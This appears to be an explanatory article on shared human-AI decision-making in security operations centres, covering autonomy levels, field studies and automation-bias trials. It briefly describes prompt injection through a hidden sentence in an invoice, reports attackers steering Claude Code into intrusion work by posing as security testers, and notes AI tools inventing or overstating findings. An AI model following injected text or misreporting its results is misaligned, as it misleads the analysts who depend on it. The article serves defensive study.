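# Symbiotic human-machine ecosystems and their security

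## What a joint human-machine decision system is

A symbiotic human-machine ecosystem is a set of people and AI systems that reach decisions together, so nobody can judge either side's performance separately. Many examples come from cyber defence, where software monitors an organisation's networks and sorts the warnings, a person decides which are real, and software then carries out much of the response. People and machines that perceive, decide and act as one unit form a joint human-machine system.

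### Licklider's proposal

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, published in March 1960, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider took the word "symbiosis" from biology. His model was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The insect's larva feeds inside the tree, and the tree cannot reproduce without the insect. He wrote that no symbiosis between people and computers existed yet.

Licklider distinguished symbiosis from two arrangements that already existed. In one, a person supplies all the initiative and the machine only extends an arm or an eye. In the other, engineers try to automate a whole process, fall short, and leave people to do whatever the machine cannot. The second is easier to build by accident, since putting a person in front of a machine's output does not make them partners.

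In the partnership Licklider wanted, people would set the goals, form hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle very unlikely situations, which he noted are together too probable to neglect. The computer would turn hypotheses into models and test them against data, run simulations, plot graphs and do the clerical work that fills the time between decisions. It could make simple evaluations of a proposed action where the statistics allowed. It would also do some diagnosis and pattern-matching, but Licklider gave it a "clearly secondary status" in those tasks.

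Licklider's argument that a human and a machine could do better together than either could alone rested partly on a study of himself. In 1957 he tried to log what he did during the hours he regarded as work, and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. On one occasion he needed to compare six experiments that had measured the same thing in different ways. It took several hours of calculation to make the figures comparable, then a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. The evidence is thin, since he was both the experimenter and the only subject, and he admitted that the sampling was inadequate. But it made the opportunity concrete, because a machine could take over the calculation and leave him to interpret the results.

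Licklider also argued that people and computers are good at different things. Computers were fast and accurate but tied to their programs, while people were slow and error-prone but could change their approach when something new turned up. He knew this argument would hold only as long as the differences did. He cited a geometry program that already worked at about the pace of Brooklyn high-school students and made similar errors, and he conceded that machines might one day do most thinking alone. He expected a long interim first, perhaps 15 years, but allowed that it "may be 10 or 500".

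One of his aims was for computers to take part in thinking that has to keep up with events. His example was a commander who formulates a problem today, sees a programmer tomorrow and receives 20 feet of printed numbers the week after, by which time the battle is over. A security analyst facing a live intrusion has the same problem.

### The pair as the unit of analysis

Licklider started from two partners and divided the tasks between them, whereas Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who founded cognitive systems engineering in the early 1980s, thought that designers should start from the whole system. In *Cognitive systems engineering*, a reprint of their 1983 paper, Hollnagel and Woods (1999) rejected taking a human-machine system apart as if it were a mechanism. They described it as an adaptive system that uses knowledge about itself and its environment to plan and change its actions. The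 operator works from a mental model of the machine, and the machine contains an "image" of the operator, which the designer has to match to the real operator. For example, a warning screen designed on the assumption that analysts read every line contains a false image of an analyst who skims.

They call the combined unit a joint cognitive system. According to Baxter's 2011 handbook entry, *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, one person alone is a cognitive system but not a joint one, while a person using an artefact is a joint cognitive system, as are two people working together. The system's purpose and the focus of the analysis determine its boundary. For example, an investigator studying how a company responds to email fraud might include the accounts clerk, while one studying fatigue among analysts might leave her out. Practitioners mostly study cases in which getting a response from the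 system takes more than a simple action, the artefact is partly unpredictable, or events run at their own pace. All three conditions hold when an analyst works with an AI system during an attack.

A joint human-machine system needs to be measured as a whole. Suppose an AI system catches 90 of every 100 malicious emails and an analyst working alone catches 80. If their misses are independent and an alarm from either one stops the message, the pair misses 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, or 2 in 100. If the analyst adopts the AI's verdict because of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it), the pair misses 10. If she distrusts the system and ignores it, the pair misses 20. The individual detection rates are the same in all three cases, so a manager who knows only those rates can't tell which result the organisation is getting.

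### Observable, predictable, directable

What passes between the partners therefore decides a good deal, and designers have tried to say what a machine must offer for the exchange to work. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, named two basics. Users have to see what the automation is doing and will do next, and they have to be able to redirect it smoothly when they see a need to step in. Later writers made predictability a requirement of its own. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, a method for designing robots that work alongside people, set out all three:

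- Observability means making the relevant parts of one's status, and of one's knowledge of the team, task and surroundings, visible to the others.
- Predictability means acting regularly enough that others can rely on one's actions when they plan their own.
- Directability means being able to direct the others and to take direction from them.

Each requirement also applies to the machine, which must pick up signals from the person, take the person's likely actions into account and be able to prompt the person, if only with a warning.

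*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) describes two cautionary cases from aviation. The most automated flight systems often left airline pilots wondering what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. Automation can also compensate for ice on a wing without any visible sign. The crew is then unaware of the problem until the system nears the limit of what it can correct, and the crew has to take over late and unprepared.

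These requirements can conflict with other design goals. Klein and colleagues warned that making a machine more adaptable may make it less predictable, so that operators become reluctant to adapt to it. Johnson and colleagues asked for enough observability, predictability and directability to support the work, and noted that too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

Their example of a blind person and a guide dog shows a further drawback, which is that the remedy for one dependence can create another. The person cannot see, so the dog provides navigation, but the person now has to control where the dog leads, which wasn't necessary before.

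### From a pair to an ecosystem

A joint system can include more than one person and more than one machine. *Work with technology*, the opening chapter of *Expertise and Technology*, a book on cooperation between people and computers, notes that in the older phrase "man-machine system" the machine may be a whole computer network and the "man" may be a team, such as a group of air traffic controllers. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, a survey of the field (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), describes networks of human-machine teams, in which each team serves as a specialised member of a larger structure.

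Besides these larger numbers, "ecosystem" implies that the members share data and change in response to each other. *Symbiotic AI for Cybersecurity*, the programme of the CRASTE research group at the University of Bari, describes a "collaborative ecosystem" in which people and AI systems co-evolve. Shared data means that one analyst's decision on Monday can alter the advice a colleague on another shift receives on Thursday, even if the two never speak. It also makes predictability harder to maintain, for the reason Klein and colleagues gave.

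The word "symbiotic" has several meanings. Chen and colleagues use it for a mutually beneficial relationship between human expertise and machine computation, in which they rate the machine's autonomy as low. An AI agent, which is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running commands or sending mail, as well as producing text, fits that definition less well. Engineers also call implants and wearable devices symbiotic when they couple closely to a body, but the subject here is shared decisions. Licklider went on to discuss displays, writing surfaces and speech recognition, although his phrase about brains and computers "coupled together very tightly" can sound like a forecast of implants.

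### One suspicious email

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools that monitor an organisation's systems for attacks and respond to them. Much of the work is triage, the first sorting of alerts into those to investigate and those to close. An alert may point to a real intrusion or to a harmless event that matches a detection rule.

Suppose a clerk in an accounts department receives an invoice from a supplier, and the sender's address is one letter off. A sensor in the mail system detects the mismatch and raises an alert. An AI system then gathers the message text, the attachment, the sender's details and some earlier tickets about similar mail. These *inputs* are the first link between the partners and the outside world.

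The AI system produces a verdict of "probably fraud", with a confidence figure and a few lines of reasons. This is the *advice* link. Its wording and layout matter as well as its accuracy. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) draws on earlier studies that found the presentation of alerts and confidence signals affects what analysts do, but notes that few experiments have compared different designs of those signals.

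The analyst reads the verdict, checks the supplier's real address and agrees. An AI agent then proposes to delete every copy of the message, block the sender and sign the clerk out of her account. It shows the analyst an approval prompt, a request for a person to allow or refuse an agent's proposed action. The analyst's answer travels along the *approval* link. The agent can carry out the plan only because the organisation has lent it access to mailboxes and accounts. These lent rights, called delegated authority, make up the *authority* link.

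Finally, the analyst closes the ticket as fraud. Her label joins the record of past cases that the AI system draws on, and engineers may use it to adjust the detection rule. This *feedback* link runs in both directions, because the analyst also learns from the outcome how far to trust the next verdict. Researchers can also use such records. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) studied analysts in a working SOC who could choose to use an AI companion on real alerts over four months. The ticketing data recorded how the analysts finally dealt with each ticket, so the researchers could examine whether they had used the companion's results.

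The division of work in this example is close to Licklider's. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research survey, analysts judge context, reason creatively about attackers, recognise threats unlike any in the AI's training data and take accountability, while AI systems process large volumes of structured data and spot anomalies. The survey finds that the evidence does not yet support leaving security-critical decisions to AI alone. Responsibility is less evenly shared than the work. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* reports that a human analyst must close the ticket and answer for the decision, even if the AI supplied incorrect information.

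The analyst in this example was *in* the loop, meaning that she approved each action. If she had been *on* the loop, the agent would have deleted the messages while she watched, ready to stop it or reverse the step. If she had been *out of* the loop, the agent would have acted by itself and she would have read about it in a log the next morning. One SOC may well use all three arrangements. For example, it might let the agent block an unknown sender without approval but require approval before the agent locks the finance director's account. Autonomy levels make finer distinctions about how much a machine may do without a person's decision.

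### How help becomes a way in

An attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can influence a system. In the invoice case, it includes the mail server and the agent's account, and also the analyst's attention, the wording of the verdict and the store of old tickets.

In prompt injection, someone places text in material an AI reads, and the AI treats that text as an instruction. For example, a sentence hidden in the invoice and addressed to the AI system might lead it to label the message harmless.

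Licklider thought that the difference between human and computer languages might be the most serious obstacle to symbiosis, because people give each other goals but give computers exact steps. AI agents now accept goals in ordinary English, which removes much of the obstacle. But the invoice is also in English, and a machine that follows plain-language instructions may follow them from anyone whose text it reads, unless its designers find a way to separate the analyst's words from the attacker's.

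The central problem of these systems is that each link that lets the partners help each other also lets an attacker act on one through the other. The sender of the invoice cannot log in to the agent's account, but he can influence how the agent uses it because the agent reads his invoice. The analyst would have no reason to believe him if he called her, but she reads a verdict based partly on text he wrote. People also influence the machines. If a flood of harmless alerts tires the analysts until they approve prompts without reading them, the agent acts on approvals that nobody considered. If the analysts then close malicious tickets as harmless, the feedback link carries the mistake into later verdicts.

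As with the guide dog, each link meets one need and creates another. Defenders can cut a link, but they lose the help it provided. For example, an AI system with no access to incoming mail is safe from instructions hidden in the messages but cannot triage them.

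## How security work is divided between people and AI

Besides cutting a link or leaving it open, a security operations center (SOC) can limit how much the machine may do on each kind of task before a person has to decide. In *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025) proposed five autonomy levels for setting these limits and a formula for choosing between them. They adapted the levels from a six-step scale for driving automation, from no automation to a fully self-driving car.

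### Five autonomy levels

| Level | What the machine does | Example task | Autonomy score (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | Nothing without an analyst | An analyst reads raw logs and blocks a hostile address by hand | About 0 |
| 1, assisted | Ranks alerts and suggests actions | Software scores alerts by severity, and an analyst resets a stolen password | 0.2–0.4 |
| 2, semi-autonomous | Prepares a response and waits for approval of critical actions | Software detects malware and asks before isolating a critical server | 0.4–0.6 |
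| 3, conditionally autonomous | Carries out defined tasks and calls a person for exceptions | An agent removes phishing emails from mailboxes while analysts supervise | 0.7–0.8 |
| 4, fully autonomous | Runs whole operations with occasional audits | An agent contains a ransomware attack, starts the recovery and writes the report | 0.9–1.0 |

The fake invoice would be handled differently at each level. At Level 1, the AI system flags the message and the analyst deletes it. At Level 2, the agent prepares the deletion and waits for her decision. At Level 3, it deletes every copy while she supervises, and at Level 4, she may learn of the fraud from an audit.

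Mohsin and colleagues place Levels 2 and 3 together under "human on the loop", but an analyst who approves an action beforehand, as at Level 2, is in the loop, at least for that action. When the analyst is busy, a critical server stays online at Level 2 until she approves isolating it, but at Level 3 the agent may isolate it unless she intervenes.

Mohsin and colleagues suggest an autonomy score of 0.8 to 1.0 for blocking an address already known to be malicious, 0.4 to 0.7 for sorting phishing emails with human review, and 0.1 to 0.3 for investigating a zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw that defenders did not know about.

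### Calculating autonomy

They link autonomy, human involvement and trust with three formulas, in which every quantity should lie between 0 and 1:

A = 1 − (w₁C + w₂R)(1 − T)

H = 1 − A

T = v₁E + v₂P + v₃(1 − U)

In the first equation, A is autonomy, C is the task's complexity, R is its risk and T is trust in the AI. Complexity and risk reduce autonomy, and the weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each counts. Trust shrinks the reduction, which applies in full when T is 0 and is halved when T is 0.5.

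In the second formula, human involvement (H) is what remains after subtracting the AI's autonomy. The third calculates trust from three weighted factors: how well the AI explains itself (E), its past performance (P) and its certainty (1 minus its uncertainty, U). The weights add up to 1.

Suppose an AI system proposes to disconnect a hospital server that an attacker appears to control. The judgement is complex (C = 0.8) and a mistake could be very harmful (R = 0.9). With w₁ and w₂ both at 0.5, the weighted sum of complexity and risk is 0.40 + 0.45 = 0.85. If trust is 0.5, A = 1 − 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.575. This is Level 2, so the system has to ask before it disconnects the server.

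If trust rises to 0.9, then A = 1 − 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.915. This is Level 4, so the system can disconnect the server by itself. Human involvement drops from 0.425 to 0.085. The risk score is still 0.9, and a mistaken disconnection would do as much harm to patients as before.

There is a reasonable argument for letting trust offset risk. If an AI makes one-fifth as many mistakes, the expected harm also falls to one-fifth, provided the mistakes are no worse than before. But this works only if trust follows the error rate, and the trust score, T, also includes explanations and the system's certainty.

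### Where the formula breaks down

At full trust, 1 − T is zero, so A equals 1 regardless of complexity and risk. The system then gets full autonomy over any action, however dangerous. Mohsin and colleagues say elsewhere that people should keep control of critical decisions, such as taking a service offline, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

The formula has the opposite problem with easy tasks. If complexity and risk are both 0.1 and the weights are 0.5, a system with zero trust gets A = 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, which puts it at Level 4. This conflicts with the framework's advice that automatically blocking known malicious addresses requires high trust.

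Better explanations can raise a system's autonomy without making it more accurate. Suppose the three trust weights are equal, explanations score 0.3, past performance scores 0.6 and uncertainty is 0.4. Trust is then (0.3 + 0.6 + (1 − 0.4)) ÷ 3 = 0.5. If the developer improves only the explanations, to 0.9, trust rises to 0.7 and autonomy over the hospital server rises to 0.745, or Level 3, but the system makes as many errors as before. Clear explanations are most useful to an analyst who checks each decision, yet here improving them removes her from most decisions. A persuasive explanation can also mislead her.

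The weights on complexity and risk can also produce meaningless scores outside the range 0 to 1, because each weight can be as high as 1 and their sum can exceed 1. If both are 1 and trust is 0.2, the hospital example gives A = 1 − 1.7 × 0.8 = −0.36, and human involvement becomes 1.36. Even valid scores can fall between levels. With the original weights and a trust of 0.6, autonomy is 0.66, which is too high for Level 2 and too low for Level 3.

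Some of these problems are easy to fix. Requiring w₁ and w₂ to sum to at most 1 prevents negative scores. A fixed cap on autonomy for dangerous actions, such as 0.6 for anything that can shut down a critical service, would keep human approval mandatory however high trust rose. Requiring a minimum level of trust for any unsupervised action would prevent the AI from doing easy tasks alone when trust is low.

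The formula for human involvement is harder to fix because it divides a fixed total between people and machines. An agent might gather all the evidence on an alert without help, and an analyst might then check every item and make the decision. Both are heavily involved, so no single value of A describes the arrangement well.

The formulas are still a useful reminder of what should make a SOC more or less cautious. They are premature as a way to calculate permissions, especially since Mohsin and colleagues give no procedure for measuring complexity, risk or trust.

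### A simulated port under attack

Mohsin and colleagues illustrated the framework with CyberAlly, an AI assistant based on OpenAI's GPT models, in a simulated SOC. The simulation used 55 virtual machines to represent a seaport. Attackers tried to falsify readings from sensors that measure the depth of the shipping channel, interfere with a conveyor belt that loads iron ore, and disrupt an autonomous train. CyberAlly sorted alerts, gathered evidence, and sent the defenders proposed responses over a chat channel.

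At first the analysts checked everything the AI produced. As they gained confidence in it, they let it handle routine classification under supervision, and later let it isolate some machines and block addresses. They sometimes had to reverse a mistaken block.

The reported gains are large. The share of false positives fell from 70 to 35 per cent, the typical investigation time from three hours to one, and the average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes. But Mohsin and colleagues do not explain where the "before" figures came from, and they describe no comparison group that faced the same attacks without CyberAlly. Some of the improvement could have come from the defenders learning with practice.

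The case study also doesn't report how many attacks were missed. A SOC needs that number as well as the number of false positives, because a system can halve its false positives by closing more alerts, including some real ones. The developers had trained CyberAlly on two years of simulated incidents and data from five cyber defence exercises, so it may have been better prepared for a staged attack than for an unfamiliar company's network.

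The exercise shows that a team can connect such an assistant to its tools and widen its permissions in steps, but it cannot show that the formula gave the right steps. The case study assigns levels to CyberAlly without reporting the complexity, risk and trust scores that would produce them, and nobody ran the same incident at two levels to see which worked better.

### What analysts asked GPT-4 in 2023

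Records from working SOCs show which tasks analysts have handed over to AI. An early set comes from eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations for attacks. It contains 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at eSentire and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, sorted the queries by task.

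The largest group of requests, 31 per cent, concerned computer commands. An analyst who found an unfamiliar command in a log would paste it in and ask what it did. Another 22 per cent were for help with text, such as making an incident description clearer, and 11 per cent concerned code, scripts and search patterns. Only about 4 per cent were for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious.

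Singh and colleagues concluded that analysts wanted evidence and explanations and preferred to make decisions themselves. That may be right, but the study's set-up also encouraged this behavior. GPT-4 had no access to the internet or to eSentire's security systems, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data. It could explain a command but could not look up which machine had run it or what happened next, so analysts had little reason to ask it for a verdict.

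Use was also uneven. One analyst sent about 600 of the queries, while 34 of the 45 analysts were in the group that used the model least. Daily queries rose from fewer than 10 in the summer of 2023 to more than 30 in early 2024. The study did not measure whether the answers were correct or whether analysts worked faster. It is best read as a record of how analysts used a chatbot before AI agents could search a SOC's systems for them.

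### Handing over the investigation

By 2026 an agent could do much more of the investigative work. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, researchers spent 14 months in a university SOC, where two doctoral students worked as analysts and built an AI companion based on the routine they had learned. Given a ticket, the companion checked whether an outside address had a bad reputation, searched the logs for the internal machine that had contacted it, identified the device and found its owner. Each search depended on the result of the one before. The companion then drafted the report that the analyst would otherwise have written.

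The AI's tools could only read data, so it could not close a ticket or disable an account. A bad run wasted some of an analyst's time but left the university's systems unchanged.

The researchers examined 108 tickets that six analysts had put through the companion between late April and the end of July 2026. The analysts used it on only three tickets in the first four weeks. They did not want to rely on its written account of what a database had returned, and one repeated every search by hand. The researchers then changed the software to attach a screenshot of each source to the draft. The language model wrote only text and could not produce the images, so an analyst could check a claim against them at a glance. In the last four weeks of the study, the companion handled 47.9 per cent of the SOC's tickets.

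Screenshots were probably only part of the reason. Analysts could also rewrite the companion's standing instructions to suit their own methods. When they did, a median of 98 per cent of the draft text was kept in the final report, compared with 70 per cent under the original instructions. Keener users may have been more likely to write their own instructions, so the comparison does not prove that customising the companion caused the difference.

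The time savings are uncertain for a similar reason. Three regular users thought the companion saved them roughly 30 to 50 per cent of their time. The system recorded how long tickets took with the companion, but the analysts themselves estimated how long they took without it.

*Non-Disruptive Disruption*, a paper by Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues for a February 2026 workshop, describes the six months they spent in a corporate security operations centre (SOC). They first demonstrated an AI tool for incident response, then learned through conversations and fieldwork which chores took up analysts' time. They worked alongside the staff and built tools with them. One tool wrote searches in a security vendor's specialised query language, another drafted explanations of how an incident had started, and a third looked for computers that had stopped reporting to the monitoring system.

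The query tool needed written examples of how analysts investigated different cases, but much of that knowledge had never been written down. The analysts were willing to talk about it but slow to document it until the SOC director required it. A month after the researchers left, two of three analysts said the tools were still in use, and one described turning to them when needed. These accounts are encouraging but weak evidence of lasting adoption, because they come from only three people. The researchers did not measure accuracy or speed.

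### Which decisions analysts kept

Analysts in the university SOC accepted the companion's research much more often than its judgement. According to *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, they used at least some of its written content on 91 per cent of the tickets. They agreed with its verdict on 67 per cent and kept its recommended action on 69 per cent.

On 34 tickets, the analyst deleted the companion's recommended action and filed the report with none. These were 24 of the 40 tickets that the companion called uncertain and 10 of the 30 that it called malicious. The companion recommended no action on the 38 tickets it judged benign, and analysts left all of those unchanged. The researchers found no case in which an analyst added a stronger action.

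Local knowledge explains many of these changes. Analysts closed 26 of the 40 uncertain alerts as benign, and 15 of those 26 came from one rule, which detects a type of tunnel that gives outsiders access to a computer behind a firewall. Students on a university network run their own devices and routinely set up such tunnels, though the same activity might be alarming in a bank. The analysts knew this, but the companion could not look it up. This fits Licklider's division of labour, in which people judge results and handle what the machine has not met.

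On seven tickets, the companion reported an attack but the analyst closed the case as harmless. The researchers considered one of these a clear error by the companion, which had mistaken a reference to a malware sample in the alert's background notes for evidence that the malware was on the machine. They considered the other six matters of judgement. On another ticket, the companion invented a suspicious web address, and the analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from.

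None of this shows how often the pair was right. The analysts read the companion's draft before reaching their own verdicts, so their agreement is not an independent check, and no outside analyst reworked the tickets. The most important gap is in the alerts that both called benign, because an intrusion the companion missed would count as an agreement if the analyst accepted its draft.

The corporate SOC's tool for finding silent computers could work out a repair and write an email to the computer's owner, but here too a staff member reviewed the email before the tool sent it, as at Level 2.

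Online discussions give a wider, less reliable view. In *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 892 posts about AI language tools from cybersecurity forums on Reddit, written between December 2022 and September 2025. Many posters described using a model to suggest explanations or connect pieces of evidence while they did the critical thinking. Others had the model triage alerts and propose responses for a person to approve. Some let it close frequent, low-impact alerts by itself and pass only the unusual ones to an analyst.

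Only five posts described AI tools handling whole classes of routine work fully autonomously. In one, a chief information security officer, the executive responsible for an organisation's security, said that a system judged how severe incidents were and could isolate computers or disable suspicious accounts. Of the 47 forum posts with a view on the tools' autonomy, 41 were negative, as were 55 of the 58 on reliability. However, 54 of the 64 posts on the tools' speed praised it.

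Nath and colleagues could not verify who the posters were or what their employers allowed, and people who discuss AI tools on Reddit may be more interested in them than most analysts are. The five posts show that somebody claims to run such a system, but they cannot be used to estimate the share of SOCs that run one.

The studies suggest that analysts have handed over much of the search for evidence but kept most decisions about how to act on it. They have handed over verdicts only in part. In 2023 few eSentire analysts asked a model for a verdict, whereas the university's companion included one in its drafts for the analyst to accept or change. This changes the analyst's job from forming a verdict to reviewing one, even when the analyst's name still goes on the ticket.

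The comparison covers different organisations with different tools, so it can't establish a steady trend. But there are signs of movement within the university SOC. Analysts sent the companion a follow-up question or correction on only 17 of the 108 tickets, and near the end one of them said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Analysts who stop working without such a tool may get less practice at the judgement they need to overrule it.

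Letting AI close minor alerts automatically also gives it more control than it seems. A wrongly closed alert may leave an intruder in the network and give nobody a reason to look again, whereas disconnecting a server by mistake soon leads to complaints that somebody investigates.

### How attackers divide the work

Attackers also have to decide what to delegate to AI. In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The report describes a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

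According to Anthropic, the operators used its coding agent, Claude Code, to run most of the campaign. The agent surveyed networks, looked for weaknesses and tested them, collected login details, searched through stolen data and documented its progress. The operators got it to do this by posing as employees of a security company carrying out defensive tests. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

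People made the most consequential choices. They selected the targets, authorised the change from surveying a network to attacking it, approved the use of stolen login details to go deeper into the network, and decided what data to take. Anthropic put the number of these decisions at four to six per campaign. This resembles Level 2, where the machine prepares each move and a person approves the critical ones.

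The percentage of the work an AI agent does can be a poor measure of who is in control. If an agent runs 90 searches and its operator makes 10 decisions, the agent has done 90 per cent of the steps, but the operator may still have decided who gets attacked and what gets stolen.

The attackers had some of the same trouble as the university's analysts. Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its results. For example, it claimed to have obtained login details that did not work and presented public information as a discovery. Anthropic described these errors as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

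Outside researchers doubted parts of the account. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticised the report for omitting indicators of compromise, technical traces such as addresses and file signatures that other defenders could search for. He also expected existing defences to detect the group's hacking tools, which were openly available. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, questioned why the models would work so reliably for attackers when they often frustrate everyone else.

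Anthropic also corrected an early statement that the campaign made thousands of requests per second. It made thousands in total, often several per second. The report does not explain how Anthropic calculated the 80 to 90 per cent share of the work, and outsiders cannot check this estimate. Anthropic had evidence that nobody else had, because it could see the group's exchanges with Claude, but it also sells AI for cyber defence and so had a commercial interest in how readers understood the threat. Its description of the agent's failures makes the account more credible, since an advertisement would probably have left them out.

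Even if that share is too high, attackers have a reason to accept more autonomy than defenders do. If an attacker's agent wastes an hour on a password that doesn't work, the operator can try another target, but if a defender's agent disconnects the wrong server, its own organisation loses the service.

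## How people decide when to rely on the machine

A defender who makes the final decision must judge for each alert whether to believe the machine. Reliance means acting on the machine's output. Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that people follow, and under-reliance is the share of right advice that they reject. Suppose an AI system gives an analyst 10 wrong verdicts and 90 right ones. If she accepts 4 of the wrong verdicts and rejects 18 of the right ones, her over-reliance is 40 per cent and her under-reliance is 20 per cent.

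She agreed with the system 76 times in 100, but we can learn little from that rate about how well she chose. If she had accepted 76 per cent of the verdicts at random, her agreement rate would have been the same, and her over-reliance would have been about 76 per cent. We therefore cannot work out either measure from the university SOC's agreement rate of 67 per cent.

Studies can also overestimate over-reliance, because people make some of the same mistakes without advice. Researchers can correct for this by including a control group that never sees the advice. They can also ask people for an answer first and count how often wrong advice leads them to abandon a correct one, as *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes in a study of pathology.

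### Automation bias and alert fatigue

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias produces two kinds of error. People commit errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. An analyst makes an error of commission if she deletes a real supplier's invoice because the AI called it fraud. She makes an error of omission if she misses a fake invoice because the AI raised no alert and she did not check for herself.

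Rejecting correct advice can do just as much harm. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own wrong judgement.

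Findings of automation bias depend partly on whom researchers test. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. All four studies that did not find the bias tested experts on work like their own. Some of the measured bias may therefore come from people who had little reason to check the machine's output.

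The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistaken suggestions when doing so took extra work. Participants with favourable attitudes to AI also made fewer corrections. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites mixed results on time pressure, with hurried people relying on automation more in some experiments and less in others.

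A more accurate machine can make automation bias worse, because after 200 correct verdicts, checking the next one looks like a waste of time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

Analysts often don't have time to investigate every alert. If an alert takes 10 minutes to investigate, one analyst can handle 48 in an eight-hour shift. If 200 arrive, she has to close most of them with little or no checking. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* says the resulting alert fatigue occurs when at least one of three quantities exceeds what the center can tolerate: the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, the share of harmless alerts that analysts label malicious, or the fall in analysts' accuracy over a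 shift. The evidence for the fall in accuracy comes largely from analysts' own impressions.

Overloaded analysts suppress whole classes of alert, skim the queue by severity and rely too much on their tools' severity scores. Fatigue therefore increases automation bias, because the score replaces a check that analysts have no time to make. Repeated approval prompts can wear people down in a similar way. Careful checking also rarely finds an attack. In one large security operations centre that the survey cites, only about 0.01 per cent of daily alerts were linked to a true attack, so an analyst who closed every alert unread would be right about 99.99 per cent of the time but miss every attack.

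### A trial with 167 analysts

The strongest evidence on how security analysts use an AI agent's advice comes from a randomised trial. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft agent that sorts the suspicious emails that staff report. Bono works at Microsoft, and the participants were 167 professional analysts from outside the company.

Each analyst judged 25 emails, of which five were malicious. Bono drew them from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of them malicious according to expert graders. He assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

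- The control group (52 analysts) received the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The aware group (56 analysts) saw the agent's verdicts and its written reasons, and received the emails that the agent called malicious first.
- The blind group (59 analysts) received the emails ordered in the same way, but without the verdicts, the reasons or any mention of AI.

The agent had judged all 93 emails correctly, so Bono planted two errors in each queue to test over-reliance. He gave one malicious email a "not malicious" verdict with plausible reasons, and one harmless email a "malicious" verdict. This left 4 of the 5 "malicious" verdicts and 19 of the 20 "not malicious" verdicts correct. He told the aware group to expect these rates, 80 and 95 per cent. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and correctly identifying a malicious email earned four times as many points as correctly identifying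 a harmless one.

| Type of email | Emails in each queue | Control group's error rate | Aware group's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, and the agent was right | 4 | 18% | 12% |
| Harmless, and the agent was right | 19 | 35% | 14% |
| Harmless, but the agent called it malicious | 1 | 48% | 54% |
| Malicious, but the agent called it not malicious | 1 | 17% | 46% |

The aware group followed 54 per cent of the false alarms, but this is not clear evidence of over-reliance, because the control group, which saw no verdict, called the same kind of email malicious 48 per cent of the time. The six-point difference could easily be chance. When the agent cleared a malicious email, the aware group missed it 46 per cent of the time, against 17 per cent for the control group. That 29-point difference is strong evidence of automation bias, and it occurred among professionals doing a familiar kind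 of task.

Bono concluded that analysts did not accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts without checking them. The aware group spent 53 per cent more time on each malicious email than the control group did, which supports his conclusion. However, each analyst saw only one planted false alarm, so a modest effect could have gone undetected.

The agent did not clearly speed up work on the whole queue. The aware group took about 50 minutes and the control group about 57, a difference that was not statistically significant. (Bono's table labels these times as seconds, but the times per email add up to the totals only if they are minutes.)

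The large gains Bono reports come from a calculation about a different arrangement, in which the agent closes every email it considers harmless and analysts see only the rest. If 12 per cent of emails are malicious and the agent makes no errors, analysts find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. If 20 per cent are malicious and the agent makes errors at the planted rates, they find 3.1 times as many.

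He calculated accuracy in the same way, using the F1 score, which combines precision (P), the share of flagged emails that are malicious, with recall (R), the share of malicious emails that are flagged: F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R). With an error-free agent, the score rose from 0.53 to 0.93, a gain of 77 per cent. With the planted error rates, it rose to 0.77, a gain of 48 per cent. Part of the 77 per cent gain comes from the set-up, because analysts who see only malicious emails cannot raise a false alarm.

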